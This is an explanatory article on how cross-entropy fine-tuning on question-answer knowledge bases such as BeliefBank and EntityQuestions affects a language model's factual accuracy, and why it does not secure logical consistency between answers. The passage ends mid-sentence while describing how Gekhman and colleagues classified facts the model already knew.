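# Cross-entropy fine-tuning on question-answer knowledge bases: what it does for a language model's factual accuracy and why it does not secure logical consistency

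## What is cross-entropy fine-tuning on a question-answer knowledge base?

Cross-entropy fine-tuning on a question-answer knowledge base is a method for making a language model more factual. A developer collects questions and their correct answers into a *knowledge base*, then trains an existing model to give those answers. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, which means further training a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The training reduces *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

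Cross-entropy fine-tuning on a question-answer knowledge base is about the simplest method one could try, and researchers who propose something more elaborate generally have to show that it does better. The method does not ensure logical consistency. After training, a model can answer "yes" to both "Is an albatross a bird?" and "Is an albatross not a bird?".

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of language models as stores of facts. It turned each fact into a sentence with a word missing and checked how highly a model ranked the right word against a fixed list of candidates. Two datasets built for other purposes in 2021 later became training material. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built EntityQuestions, introduced in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), to test search systems that find relevant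 passages in Wikipedia. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues built the other dataset, introduced in *BeliefBank* (2021), to measure whether a model's answers agree with one another. They avoided fine-tuning, arguing that it needs expensive data and may disrupt the model's performance on other tasks.

### Next-token probabilities and beliefs

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" followed by "A:". We would expect "Charles" to get a high probability. If we add "Charles" to the text and run the model again, "Darwin" should be the most probable next token. The model generates longer answers by repeating this step.

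The same step can sort things into classes. To find out whether a sentence is favourable, one can put it to the model, ask for its sentiment, and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". Reading a belief from a model works in the same way. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, ask "Is an albatross a bird?" and define

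p("an albatross is a bird" is true) = p("yes" | "Is an albatross a bird?")

where the bar means "given the preceding text", and where other affirmative tokens such as "true" may stand in for "yes". If the most likely next token is affirmative, the model's *belief* about the statement is "true". If it is "no" or an equivalent, the belief is "false", and if it is anything else they record the belief as undetermined. The word makes no claim about inner experience. Kassner and colleagues use it in much the same sense: for them a belief is a sentence, a true/false label, and a strength between 0 and 1.

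A model's measured beliefs depend a good deal on the prompt format. Calanzone and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 2,635 statements from EntailmentBank, a set of mostly scientific statements linked by implication. When the prompt asked for "yes" or "no", the model produced neither for 1,441 of them. When it asked for "true" or "false", the number of invalid answers fell to 278. So a belief in this sense depends on both the model and the prompt format, and a change in measured beliefs after fine-tuning may partly be a change in how well the model follows the format.

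### Two forms of knowledge base

BeliefBank consists of simple sentences with truth values, such as "an eagle is a bird" (true) and "an eagle is a mammal" (false), and constraints between sentences. Kassner and colleagues gathered 1,836 implications, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations. The constraints also include 388 pairs of rules for categories that exclude each other, such as fish and birds.

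To produce the truth values, Kassner and colleagues picked an entity such as "poodle", substituted it for X throughout the constraints, and labelled by hand only the sentences that no other sentence implied. They then derived the remaining labels from the constraints. This produced 12,525 labelled sentences about 85 animals and plants. They call the labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions, such as dogs with no tail. They used a separate set of 1,072 facts about seven entities to adjust their system, and Calanzone and colleagues later drew their training data from that set. False statements outnumber true ones in that data by roughly nine to one.

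EntityQuestions has open questions with short answers. Each question comes from a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ron Konopka, occupation, geneticist), in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Sciavolino and colleagues chose 24 common relations, leaving out those with only a few possible answers, such as gender. They wrote a question template for each relation, such as "Where was [E] born?" or "What is the capital of [E]?". The subject replaces [E], and the object is the answer.

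The search systems that answered these questions could draw on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on the same questions trains a model in *closed-book question answering*, where it gets no documents and has to answer from the information stored in its parameters.

The form of the question affects what can be measured. A true/false question already contains the candidate fact, and the model only has to accept or reject it, so guessing succeeds fairly often. An open question requires the model to produce the name itself. However, EntityQuestions has no constraints between its facts, so it can be used to check whether a model's answers are correct but provides no ready-made test of whether they are consistent with one another.

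### The loss

Take a question q with correct answer a. The cross-entropy loss for this one pair is

L(q, a) = −log p(a | q)

with the natural logarithm. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.693. At 0.9 it is 0.105, and at 0.99 it is 0.010. A probability of 1 would bring it to zero. In the other direction it grows without limit: a model that gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.605 on that question.

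The term "cross-entropy" comes from information theory. The cross-entropy between a target distribution and a model's distribution is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the target probability times the negative logarithm of the model's probability. Here the target distribution assigns all its probability to the correct answer, so the sum reduces to the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that answer.

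Many answers run to more than one token. The probability of the whole answer is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the answer so far, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L(q, a) = −[log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … ]

Suppose the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "Darwin" 0.95. The full answer has probability 0.76, and the loss is 0.223 + 0.051 = 0.274.

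For a knowledge base of N pairs, the loss is the average over all of them:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

If the knowledge base held three questions, with answer probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the loss would be 0.270, and most of it would come from the first question. Software often averages the loss over answer tokens instead of answers, which gives a three-token answer three times the weight of a one-token answer. The two averages are normally the same for "yes" and "no", since each is usually a single token.

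### One training run

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on 6,142 question-answer pairs from EntityQuestions.

The first step is to format each question-answer pair as an input and a target. The input is the instruction "Answer the following question." followed by the question, such as "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?", and the target is just the answer, "geneticist". For true/false data, the instruction also has to name the permitted answers. When training their larger models, Calanzone and colleagues switched randomly between two pairs of labels to make the result less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

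Next, the software joins the question and answer into one sequence, and the model computes a probability for each token from the correct tokens before it, even where the model would have generated something else. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a tool that does this kind of training, states that for prompt-completion data the loss covers only the completion by default. The question's tokens provide context but add nothing to the loss, so the training does not reward the model for predicting how people phrase questions.

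To update the model, the software averages the loss over a batch of questions (128 here) and calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower that average. It then moves every parameter a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the step size. The upward push on an answer token's score shrinks as the model gets better at predicting that token. If the model gives the token probability p, the push is 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. One pass through the training set, or *epoch*, takes about 48 updates at this batch size.

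Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the setup with newer open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Half of their training questions concerned facts that the model could reliably produce before fine-tuning, and the other half concerned facts that it never produced.

| Study | Model | Training data | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | 6,142 EntityQuestions pairs | 0.00001 | 128 |
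| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 7B), Llama 3.1 (8B) | 16,000 EntityQuestions pairs | 0.00005 | 16 |
| Calanzone and colleagues | Macaw-Large (770M) | BeliefBank statements | 0.0003 | 4, with gradient accumulation |
| Calanzone and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B | BeliefBank statements | 0.0003 | 64 |

Fine-tuning methods also differ in which parameters they change. Gekhman and colleagues updated all of them. Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

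The last decision is when to stop training. Gekhman and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, or about 2,400 updates, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. After each epoch, they also checked its accuracy on a development set, a group of questions kept out of training. Accuracy on this set typically peaked between the fifth and tenth epochs. Keeping the model from that peak, called *early stopping*, usually gave better results on new questions than keeping the fully trained model. Calanzone and colleagues fixed the number of epochs in advance, at three for Macaw and five for LLaMA-2.

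### Accuracy and consistency

*Factual accuracy* is agreement between the model's answers and the knowledge base, normally measured on questions held out of training. The usual test for open questions is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as the recorded one. This is a little too strict. Gekhman and colleagues reviewed 100 answers that the model gave before fine-tuning and that failed the test. They judged 90 to be wrong and the other 10 to be paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail.

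BeliefBank has many fewer true statements than false ones, so accuracy can be misleading. If a dataset has nine false statements for every true one, a model that answers "no" to everything is right about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore report the *F1 score* on true statements, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the statements the model affirms that are true) and recall (the fraction of the true statements that it affirms). A model that always answers "no" has an F1 score of zero.

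Accuracy compares answers with the knowledge base one at a time. Consistency concerns how several answers stand to each other.

*Negation consistency* holds when the model affirms exactly one of a statement and its negation. Calanzone and colleagues report that LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model in its family, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?". Denying both would also have been a violation. The model would be consistent if its two probabilities of "true" added up to 1 (leaving aside an exact tie), but it computes them from two different prompts, and nothing in its construction makes them do so. Detecting the contradiction requires asking both questions. Kassner and colleagues use the label "false" on a sentence to mean that the system takes its negation to be true, so their notation cannot represent this kind of contradiction.

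*Implication consistency* involves two statements, an antecedent and a consequent that follows from it. If it is true that an albatross is a bird, the model should affirm that an albatross is an animal. A model breaks this rule only when the antecedent is true and it denies the consequent. The consequent can also be negative. If an albatross is an animal, then it is not a virus, yet LLaMA-2 70B labelled "an albatross is a virus" as true.

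*Self-consistency* is consistency among the model's own answers, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model denies that an albatross is a bird and also denies that it is an animal. Both answers are wrong, but they do not break the rule that birds are animals, because the model never affirmed the antecedent. The second answer does break the rule when checked against the knowledge base, which records that an albatross is a bird. Calanzone and colleagues report consistency measured both ways. Their self-consistency score is the share of rules with an affirmed antecedent whose consequent the model also affirms. If a model affirms very little, few rules are tested, so a high score is weaker evidence of consistency.

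A model's accuracy can improve while its negation consistency gets worse. If a model answers "no" to "Is an albatross a bird?" and "yes" to "Is an albatross not a bird?", both answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other. If the first answer then changes to "yes", one of the two is right, but the model contradicts itself.

### Why it serves as the baseline

Most proposals for better factual training keep the questions, the answers and the cross-entropy loss, and add something to them. This makes plain cross-entropy training the natural baseline. If both models start from the same weights and see the same facts, any difference in the results should come from the addition. Kaplan and colleagues use this baseline to test methods for preventing a model from losing old facts as it learns new ones, and Calanzone and colleagues use it to test a loss that includes logical rules.

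Calanzone and colleagues call minimising cross-entropy over a knowledge base "a simple strategy to make an LLM more factual", but they add that the gain in factual consistency does not prevent a model from violating other simple constraints, such as not contradicting itself. This is plausible because the loss has a term for each question but none for any relation between two questions. In their tests on BeliefBank, the baseline scores poorly on several of the consistency measures.

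In their survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) also conclude that training on large question-answering datasets is not enough to secure consistency. They cite Calanzone and colleagues and some earlier work for this, so it is not really independent support. They give an example from that earlier work. Macaw, a question-answering model fine-tuned on about 400,000 question-answer pairs, answered "yes" to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "yes" to "Does a bird have wings?", but then "no" to "Does a magpie have wings?".

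## What does minimising the loss guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Minimising the loss moves the model's answer to each question in the knowledge base towards the recorded one. The loss doesn't constrain the model's answers to any other questions, including those about the negations and consequences of the recorded facts. A model could therefore contradict itself about magpies, as Macaw did, and still have a training loss close to zero.

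### The optimum on a listed question

Some knowledge bases contain the same question several times, with answers that disagree. Let d(a | q) be the share of the entries for question q that have answer a. The expected cross-entropy on q splits into two parts:

−Σ d(a | q) log p(a | q) = H(d) + KL(d ‖ p)

The entropy, H(d) = −Σ d log d, measures how much the recorded answers disagree. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(d ‖ p) = Σ d log(d/p), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the recorded shares. The entropy depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the divergence. The divergence cannot fall below zero, because log x is never more than x − 1:

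−KL(d ‖ p) = Σ d log(p/d) ≤ Σ (p − d) ≤ 0

Equality holds only when p = d for every answer, so a model minimises its loss on a question by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the data.

Suppose "Does a dog have a tail?" appears four times, three times with "yes" and once with "no". The lowest possible loss is 0.562, which the model reaches by giving "yes" a probability of 0.75. The loss rises to 0.655 if that probability is 0.9, and to 0.693 if it is 0.5.

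Most knowledge bases have one answer per question. The entropy is then zero, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded answer a probability of 1, whether or not that answer is true. A model with finite scores can only approach that probability.

### Questions the knowledge base leaves out

Each term of the loss concerns a single listed question. If we hold the probabilities on the listed questions fixed, we can therefore change the probabilities on all unlisted questions without changing the loss.

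Take a knowledge base with a single entry, "Is an albatross a bird?", answered "yes". Here are three models that fit it equally well, with the probability that each gives to "yes":

| Question | Listed? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an albatross a bird? | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Is an albatross not a bird? | No | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Is an albatross an animal? | No | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
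| Training loss | | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Model A is consistent. Model B affirms both a statement and its negation. Model C affirms that an albatross is a bird and denies that it is an animal, so it breaks the rule that birds are animals. Driving the loss lower would not separate them, since we could replace 0.99 with 0.999999 in the top row and leave the other rows alone. Nor would thousands of extra facts, as long as the two unlisted questions stayed off the list. (A semantic loss, which depends on the probability that the answers satisfy a rule, would give the models different values.)

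These models are easy to write as lookup tables. A developer could also produce something like Model B by training a neural network on the listed question and on the negated question paired with the wrong answer "yes". Nobody would do this on purpose, but the example shows that a low loss is compatible with contradiction. It does not show how often ordinary training leads to contradiction.

### When accuracy is enough

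If the correct answers to a set of questions must obey some rule and a model's answers break it, at least one of the model's answers is wrong. It follows that a model whose answers are all correct obeys every such rule. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses broken rules to detect errors on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

The argument extends to models that make some mistakes. Consider a set of rules that each connect two statements. Let e₁ be the share of rules in which the model gets the first statement wrong, and e₂ the share in which it gets the second wrong. Every violation needs at least one of these errors, so

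share of rules violated ≤ e₁ + e₂

With both error rates at 3%, the model violates at most 6% of the rules. If it answers only "yes" or "no", it violates negation consistency when exactly one answer in a pair is wrong, so the violation rate is 6% if the errors never fall on the same pair and zero if they always do.

The bound counts errors per rule, and one statement can appear in many rules, so a model with high ordinary accuracy can still break many rules. Suppose 100 true statements each imply that an albatross is an animal, and the model affirms all 100 but denies that an albatross is an animal. It has made one mistake in 101 answers, so its ordinary accuracy is about 99%, but it has broken all 100 rules. The bound still holds because the error rate on consequents, counted per rule, is 100%.

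The bound also limits violations as a share of all rules, whereas the self-consistency score that Calanzone and colleagues use counts only rules whose antecedent the model affirms. If a model affirms one antecedent in ten, violations of 6% of all rules could be violations of 60% of the rules that count. The bound also assumes that the truth obeys the rule. A perfectly accurate model would break BeliefBank's rule about dogs and tails whenever it correctly described a dog without a tail.

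The average loss also limits the error rate on listed questions. A wrong answer means the correct one had a probability of at most 0.5, and so a loss of at least 0.693. If the average loss is 0.02, at most 0.02/0.693, or 2.9%, of the answers can be wrong. If the knowledge base lists every statement next to its negation, the model contradicts itself on at most 5.8% of the pairs. Minimising the plain loss can therefore secure negation consistency to any desired degree on pairs where both questions are in the data and the model fits them.

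Scoring both questions penalises incoherent probabilities whatever the facts are. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved this for a broad class of scoring rules in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting the probabilities they actually hold, and the logarithmic score is one such rule. For any set of probabilities that violates the probability calculus, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible state of the world. For example, if a model assigns 0.99 to both a statement and its negation, its total logarithmic penalty is 4.615 whichever is true. Assigning 0.5 to both would reduce the penalty to 1.386 in either case.

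The theorem also covers implication. Predd and colleagues give the example of assigning 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it, like giving 0.95 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.55 to "an albatross is an animal". Under the squared-error score, the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.9 does better in all three possible cases. But the theorem applies only to events that receive a score, and a question outside the training data receives none.

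A model that answered every question correctly, including negations, would therefore be consistent, but a finite knowledge base cannot list every question. Adding the negation of each of the 1,072 BeliefBank statements used for training would give 2,144 statements. Joining every pair of the original statements with "and" would add another 574,056, not counting longer combinations and rephrasings. For most of these questions, consistency depends on how the model generalises.

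### What decides the unlisted answers

A neural network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so training it on one question can change its answers to others. Fine-tuning can therefore change answers to questions outside the training data, which a lookup table would leave unchanged.

Describe each question x by a list of numbers φ(x), its features, and let the model have a weight for each feature. The "yes" score is the inner product s(x) = w · φ(x), meaning the sum of each weight times the corresponding feature. The probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the recorded answer is "yes", the loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)φ(x). A gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights to

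w + η(1 − p)φ(x)

For any other question x′, the "yes" score therefore changes by

Δs(x′) = η(1 − p) φ(x) · φ(x′)

The inner product determines how much the step changes the model's output on x′ and in which direction, but the formula does not include the correct answer to x′.

Now let the features simply record which content words, and whether the word "not", occur in the question. All weights start at zero, so every probability starts at 0.5. After one step on "Is an albatross a bird?" with the answer "yes" and a learning rate of 1, we get:

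| Question | Features shared with the trained question | Change in "yes" score | New probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an albatross a bird? | albatross, bird | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| Is an albatross not a bird? | albatross, bird | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| Is an albatross an animal? | albatross | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| Is an albatross a virus? | albatross | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| Is a daffodil a flower? | none | 0 | 0.50 |

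The statement and its negation rise together because further steps on the same question never change the weight for "not", which doesn't appear in it. By the time the trained question reaches 0.99, so has its negation, and the linear model has become Model B. The true consequent "animal" and the falsehood "virus" also rise by equal amounts.

Listing the negated question with the answer "no" would fix this pair by giving "not" a large negative weight, but it would not teach the model negation. Suppose the "yes" scores for "bird" and "virus" are 4.6 and −4.6, and the weight for "not" is −9.2. The score for "Is an albatross not a bird?" is then −4.6, so the model correctly answers "no". But the score for "Is an albatross not a virus?" is −13.8, so the model answers "no" when it should answer "yes". Negation has to reverse the sign of a score, but a fixed weight for "not" shifts every score by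 the same amount. Every possible update would move the scores of a statement and its negation by equal amounts in opposite directions only if their features were opposite: φ(not x) = −φ(x).

If the recorded answer is "no", the corresponding step changes the score of x′ by −ηp φ(x) · φ(x′), so everything that overlaps with the trained question falls. This matters for BeliefBank, where false statements greatly outnumber true ones. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, fine-tuned Macaw-Large on statements that serve as antecedents in the rules, leaving out those that appear only as consequents. They then tested it on entities that were not in the training data:

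| Training data | F1 on consequents | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Antecedents only | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.99 | 0.98 |

After training on antecedents alone, the model could affirm almost no true consequents. The paper attributes this to the imbalance between "no" and "yes" answers, which led the model to label almost any statement false, and to the absence of consequents from the training data. The one-step formula would predict something similar, because nine "no" steps for every "yes" step push the features that most questions share towards "no". The self-consistency score of 0.72 probably overstates how well the model still followed the rules, because it also affirmed few true antecedents (its F1 score on them was 0.13).

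Adding consequents about other entities to the data repaired most of the damage. So a consequent does not need its own entry if the data has enough similar ones. But this again depends on overlap, and the loss still does not include the rule itself.

### From the toy model to real networks

The linear formula has a counterpart for neural networks. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training on one example affects predictions on another, derives it with a first-order approximation. For a small step on question x with answer y, the log-probabilities of the answers to x′ change by approximately

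Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Under cross-entropy, G is the vector of prediction errors, with entries p − 1 for the recorded answer and p for each of the others. K is a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the scores on the two questions. It corresponds to φ(x) · φ(x′), because in a linear model the gradient of the score is the feature vector. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, given that the probabilities must add up to one. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate.

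The thesis illustrates the formula with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but had almost no effect for an image of a 0. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the same analysis to language models. They hypothesise that it explains why a fine-tuned model may answer question A with facts from the answer to question B.

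Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out two conditions for fine-tuning to behave like a linear model, so that a first-order approximation stays accurate over a whole training run. Each update must change the outputs roughly as the gradients predict, and the gradients must stay roughly as they were before training. In experiments on 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often came close to this, provided that a meaningful prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. Asking for "yes" or "no" in natural language is similar, though their models were of an older type that predicts masked words.

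They also found that the formula depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice for language models, rescales each parameter's update. Early in training, its steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradients, so the factor 1 − p largely drops out of the formula and the inner product changes form.

Other work makes weaker or different assumptions. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes only that the relative strength of examples' influence on one another stays roughly stable during full-parameter fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that the linear description applies when an explicit penalty keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values. The formula therefore seems a reasonable guide to short or gentle fine-tuning, but a less certain one when training runs for 50 epochs.

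### Do a fact and its negation rise together in real models?

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) tested this in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*. They took 410 pairs of sentences such as "The capital of France is …" and "The capital of France is not …", and scored both sentences in each pair by the log-probability of the same completion, such as "Paris". They computed the gradients of the two scores and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A local update would automatically keep the pair consistent only if the similarity were −1.

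The average similarity was 0.85 for Qwen3-4B, 0.86 for Qwen3-30B and 0.62 for OLMo-3-7B, so the larger Qwen model was no better than the smaller one. A training step that makes "Paris" more likely after the plain sentence will therefore typically also make it more likely after the negated one. To save computation, Chang and colleagues used only the gradients for the last block of the network and the output layer. Some of the similarity may come from both scores sharing a target word, since the same parameters produce "Paris" in both cases.

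They also checked the first-order prediction by changing one layer of Qwen3-4B for each of 100 facts and comparing the actual change in score with the predicted one. For parameter changes of length up to 0.001, the ratio of the two was between 0.97 and 1.00. At 0.01 it was 0.89, and at 0.1 it fell to 0.21. The approximation is good for single small updates, but a long training run may move the parameters well outside the range where it holds.

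Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, observed the joint rise after *knowledge editing*, which changes selected parameters to replace one fact with another. After they edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with "Syria", the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across many edits, the gains in log-likelihood for the original and negated sentences were almost proportional, and their gradients were very similar. This fits the formula well, but Qin and colleagues note that the correlation they found does not establish a cause.

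Both sets of tests used sentence completion. The BeliefBank baseline is trained on questions that share the target "yes" or "no", so the effects could differ in size.

Implication raises a further difficulty. "If A then B" is equivalent to "not (A and not B)", so a model whose updates automatically respected implications would have to handle both "not" and "and". Chang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, linear updates cannot do this. (They derive a separate condition for reversed facts.) Let u be the gradient for a statement A, so that the gradient for "not A" is −u. Suppose some function F produces the gradient for "A and B" from those for A and B, and is linear in each of them. The proof then goes as follows:

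1. "A and A" means the same as A, so F(u, u) = u.
2. "Not A and not A" means the same as "not A", so F(−u, −u) = −u.
3. Since F is linear in each argument, the two minus signs cancel, and F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u.
4. Hence u = −u, which is possible only if u is zero.

A zero gradient would mean that no small update could change the model's score for A. The theorem is sound, but it relies on strong assumptions, including that consistency holds for every possible direction of update. Chang and colleagues describe the theorem as a stress test. A particular training run could still end with consistent answers, either because the data move the parameters in a suitable direction or because larger updates change the gradients.

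### What pre-training adds

Unlike the toy model, which started with no knowledge, a real model has been trained on a great deal of text before fine-tuning starts and may already handle negation well. This difference matters in two ways.

Whether a contradiction results depends partly on the model's starting probabilities. Suppose that before fine-tuning a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 on "Is an albatross a bird?" and 0.01 on its negation. If a step raises both scores by 1, the probability of "yes" on the negation rises only to 0.027, so the model still answers "no" to it. Positive overlap leads to a contradiction only if the increase is large enough or later steps fail to undo it.

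The other is that a pre-trained network's features depend on the whole sentence rather than on a list of words that happens to include "not", and part of them may reverse under negation even when the gradients as a whole point in similar directions. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models can learn from a negation inside a sentence. The study fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on documents about invented claims, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. When the documents denied the claim within the sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win"), the models affirmed it in 0% of test answers for one claim and 7% for another.

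By contrast, when documents told the story as true but surrounded it with warnings that it was false, training raised Qwen3.5-397B's average rate of belief across six claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. This was close to the 92.4% reached by training on the same documents without warnings. The rate was only 15.3% when the documents with warnings were in the prompt instead. The model could therefore interpret the warnings when they were in its prompt, but after training on the same text it mostly answered as if the claims were true.

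## How much more accurate does the training make a model, and on which questions?

The accuracy of a fine-tuned model depends heavily on how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. A model trained for enough epochs can reproduce almost every trained answer. It is less reliable on reworded questions, where scores range from below 20% to above 90% depending on the form, amount and variety of the training text. The gain is much smaller on questions about facts missing from the training data, and nearly all of it comes from facts the model could already produce sometimes.

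### Early results with T5

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, fine-tuned T5 on three sets of questions and answers. T5 is a family of Google models pre-trained to fill in missing stretches of text. The models had no documents to consult when answering. As model size increased from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, the score rose from 25.9% to 32.6% on Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into a search engine, and from 29.1% to 50.1% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

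Roberts and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, but accuracy on held-out questions typically levelled off after a few hundred. We would expect this if the facts came from pre-training and the fine-tuning mostly taught the model to use them to answer questions. They also warned that the training objective doesn't guarantee a model will learn any particular fact.

The overall scores hid large differences between questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 28–34% of the test questions in three popular datasets repeated a training question, usually with only a word or two changed. Between 58% and 72% of the test answers also appeared somewhere among the training answers. They split the scores on Natural Questions accordingly:

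| Test questions | T5, 11B (%) | BART (%) | Lookup of the most similar training question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.6 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Question repeated from training | 77.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| New question, answer seen in training | 22.2 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| New question, new answer | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Questions repeated from the training set made up about a third of the test set but roughly two-thirds of the questions T5 answered correctly. BART, a weaker model, did no better overall than a program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer.

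Later researchers separated training and test questions more carefully. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, removed training questions about any subject that also appeared in their test set.

### Trained facts

Models can memorise trained answers very well. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on biomedical and academic facts. The models could answer only 4–6% of the questions before training and at least 97% afterwards, but they did far worse on questions that combined two of the facts.

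Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, had less success with fairly light training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20 epochs to match 800 medical terms with their codes in a standard catalogue, such as "ataxia" with HP:0001251. The model gave the right code for 2.8% of the terms at the start, and by the end it had produced the right code for 71.9%. They mention earlier work suggesting that training for up to 100 epochs might bring this close to 100%.

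Rewording the questions makes them harder. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, collected 126 facts about events too recent for the models to have seen in pre-training. They trained each model on the facts in one of four formats, then asked questions that shared no words with the training questions except essential names. Before training, most models answered 5–10% of these correctly. The averages after training were:

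| Training task | What the model learns to produce | Reworded questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | The answer to a question | 48% |
| Filling in blanks | The missing part of a sentence | 32% |
| Text to JSON | The same fact as structured data | 20% |
| Translation | The English version of a French sentence | 17% |

(The five models whose scores Jan and colleagues list individually average 53% after question answering, a little above their headline figure.)

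They attribute the differences to how deeply each task makes the model engage with the content. There may be a simpler explanation. In translation and conversion to JSON, the prompt already contains the fact, so the model can give the target tokens a high probability by copying or translating it. The gradient is then small, and little of it favours storing the fact. In question answering, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to produce it from its parameters. Question answering also has the advantage of matching the test format. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

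In the Qwen 2.5 family, retention after question-answer training rose with model size, from 38% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72% at 72 billion. But the five listed models scored only 21–30% on broader questions that required applying a fact.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives better evidence on the role of format. Models learned invented facts and were tested on 300 of them in forms that the training had never used. When the training data contained only plain statements, accuracy on one such form, a list, was 0.0%. When the experimenters rewrote 5% of the facts as requests, leaving the 300 tested facts as statements, accuracy rose to 38.1%. Rewriting 20% raised it to 74.4%. When they instead added paraphrased statements for the 5%, accuracy was only 0.3%.

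So the model had stored the 300 facts in some form but could not retrieve them on request, and training on other facts largely fixed this. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a similar transfer. Models first memorised 100 facts per relation with an arbitrary token in place of a meaningful question, and were then trained on half of those facts with ten English prompts. What they learned from these prompts carried over to other languages.

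Training on varied questions also seems to make answers more exact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement often gave answers that were only approximately right, so they scored 27.4 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. Training on 24 varied prompts per fact reduced the gap to 5.4 points.

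### Known and unknown facts

For questions about untrained facts, it matters what the model knew before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues estimated this for every question in their data. They put each question to PaLM 2-S with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt they recorded one *greedy* answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). They then used these 170 answers to assign the fact to one of four categories:

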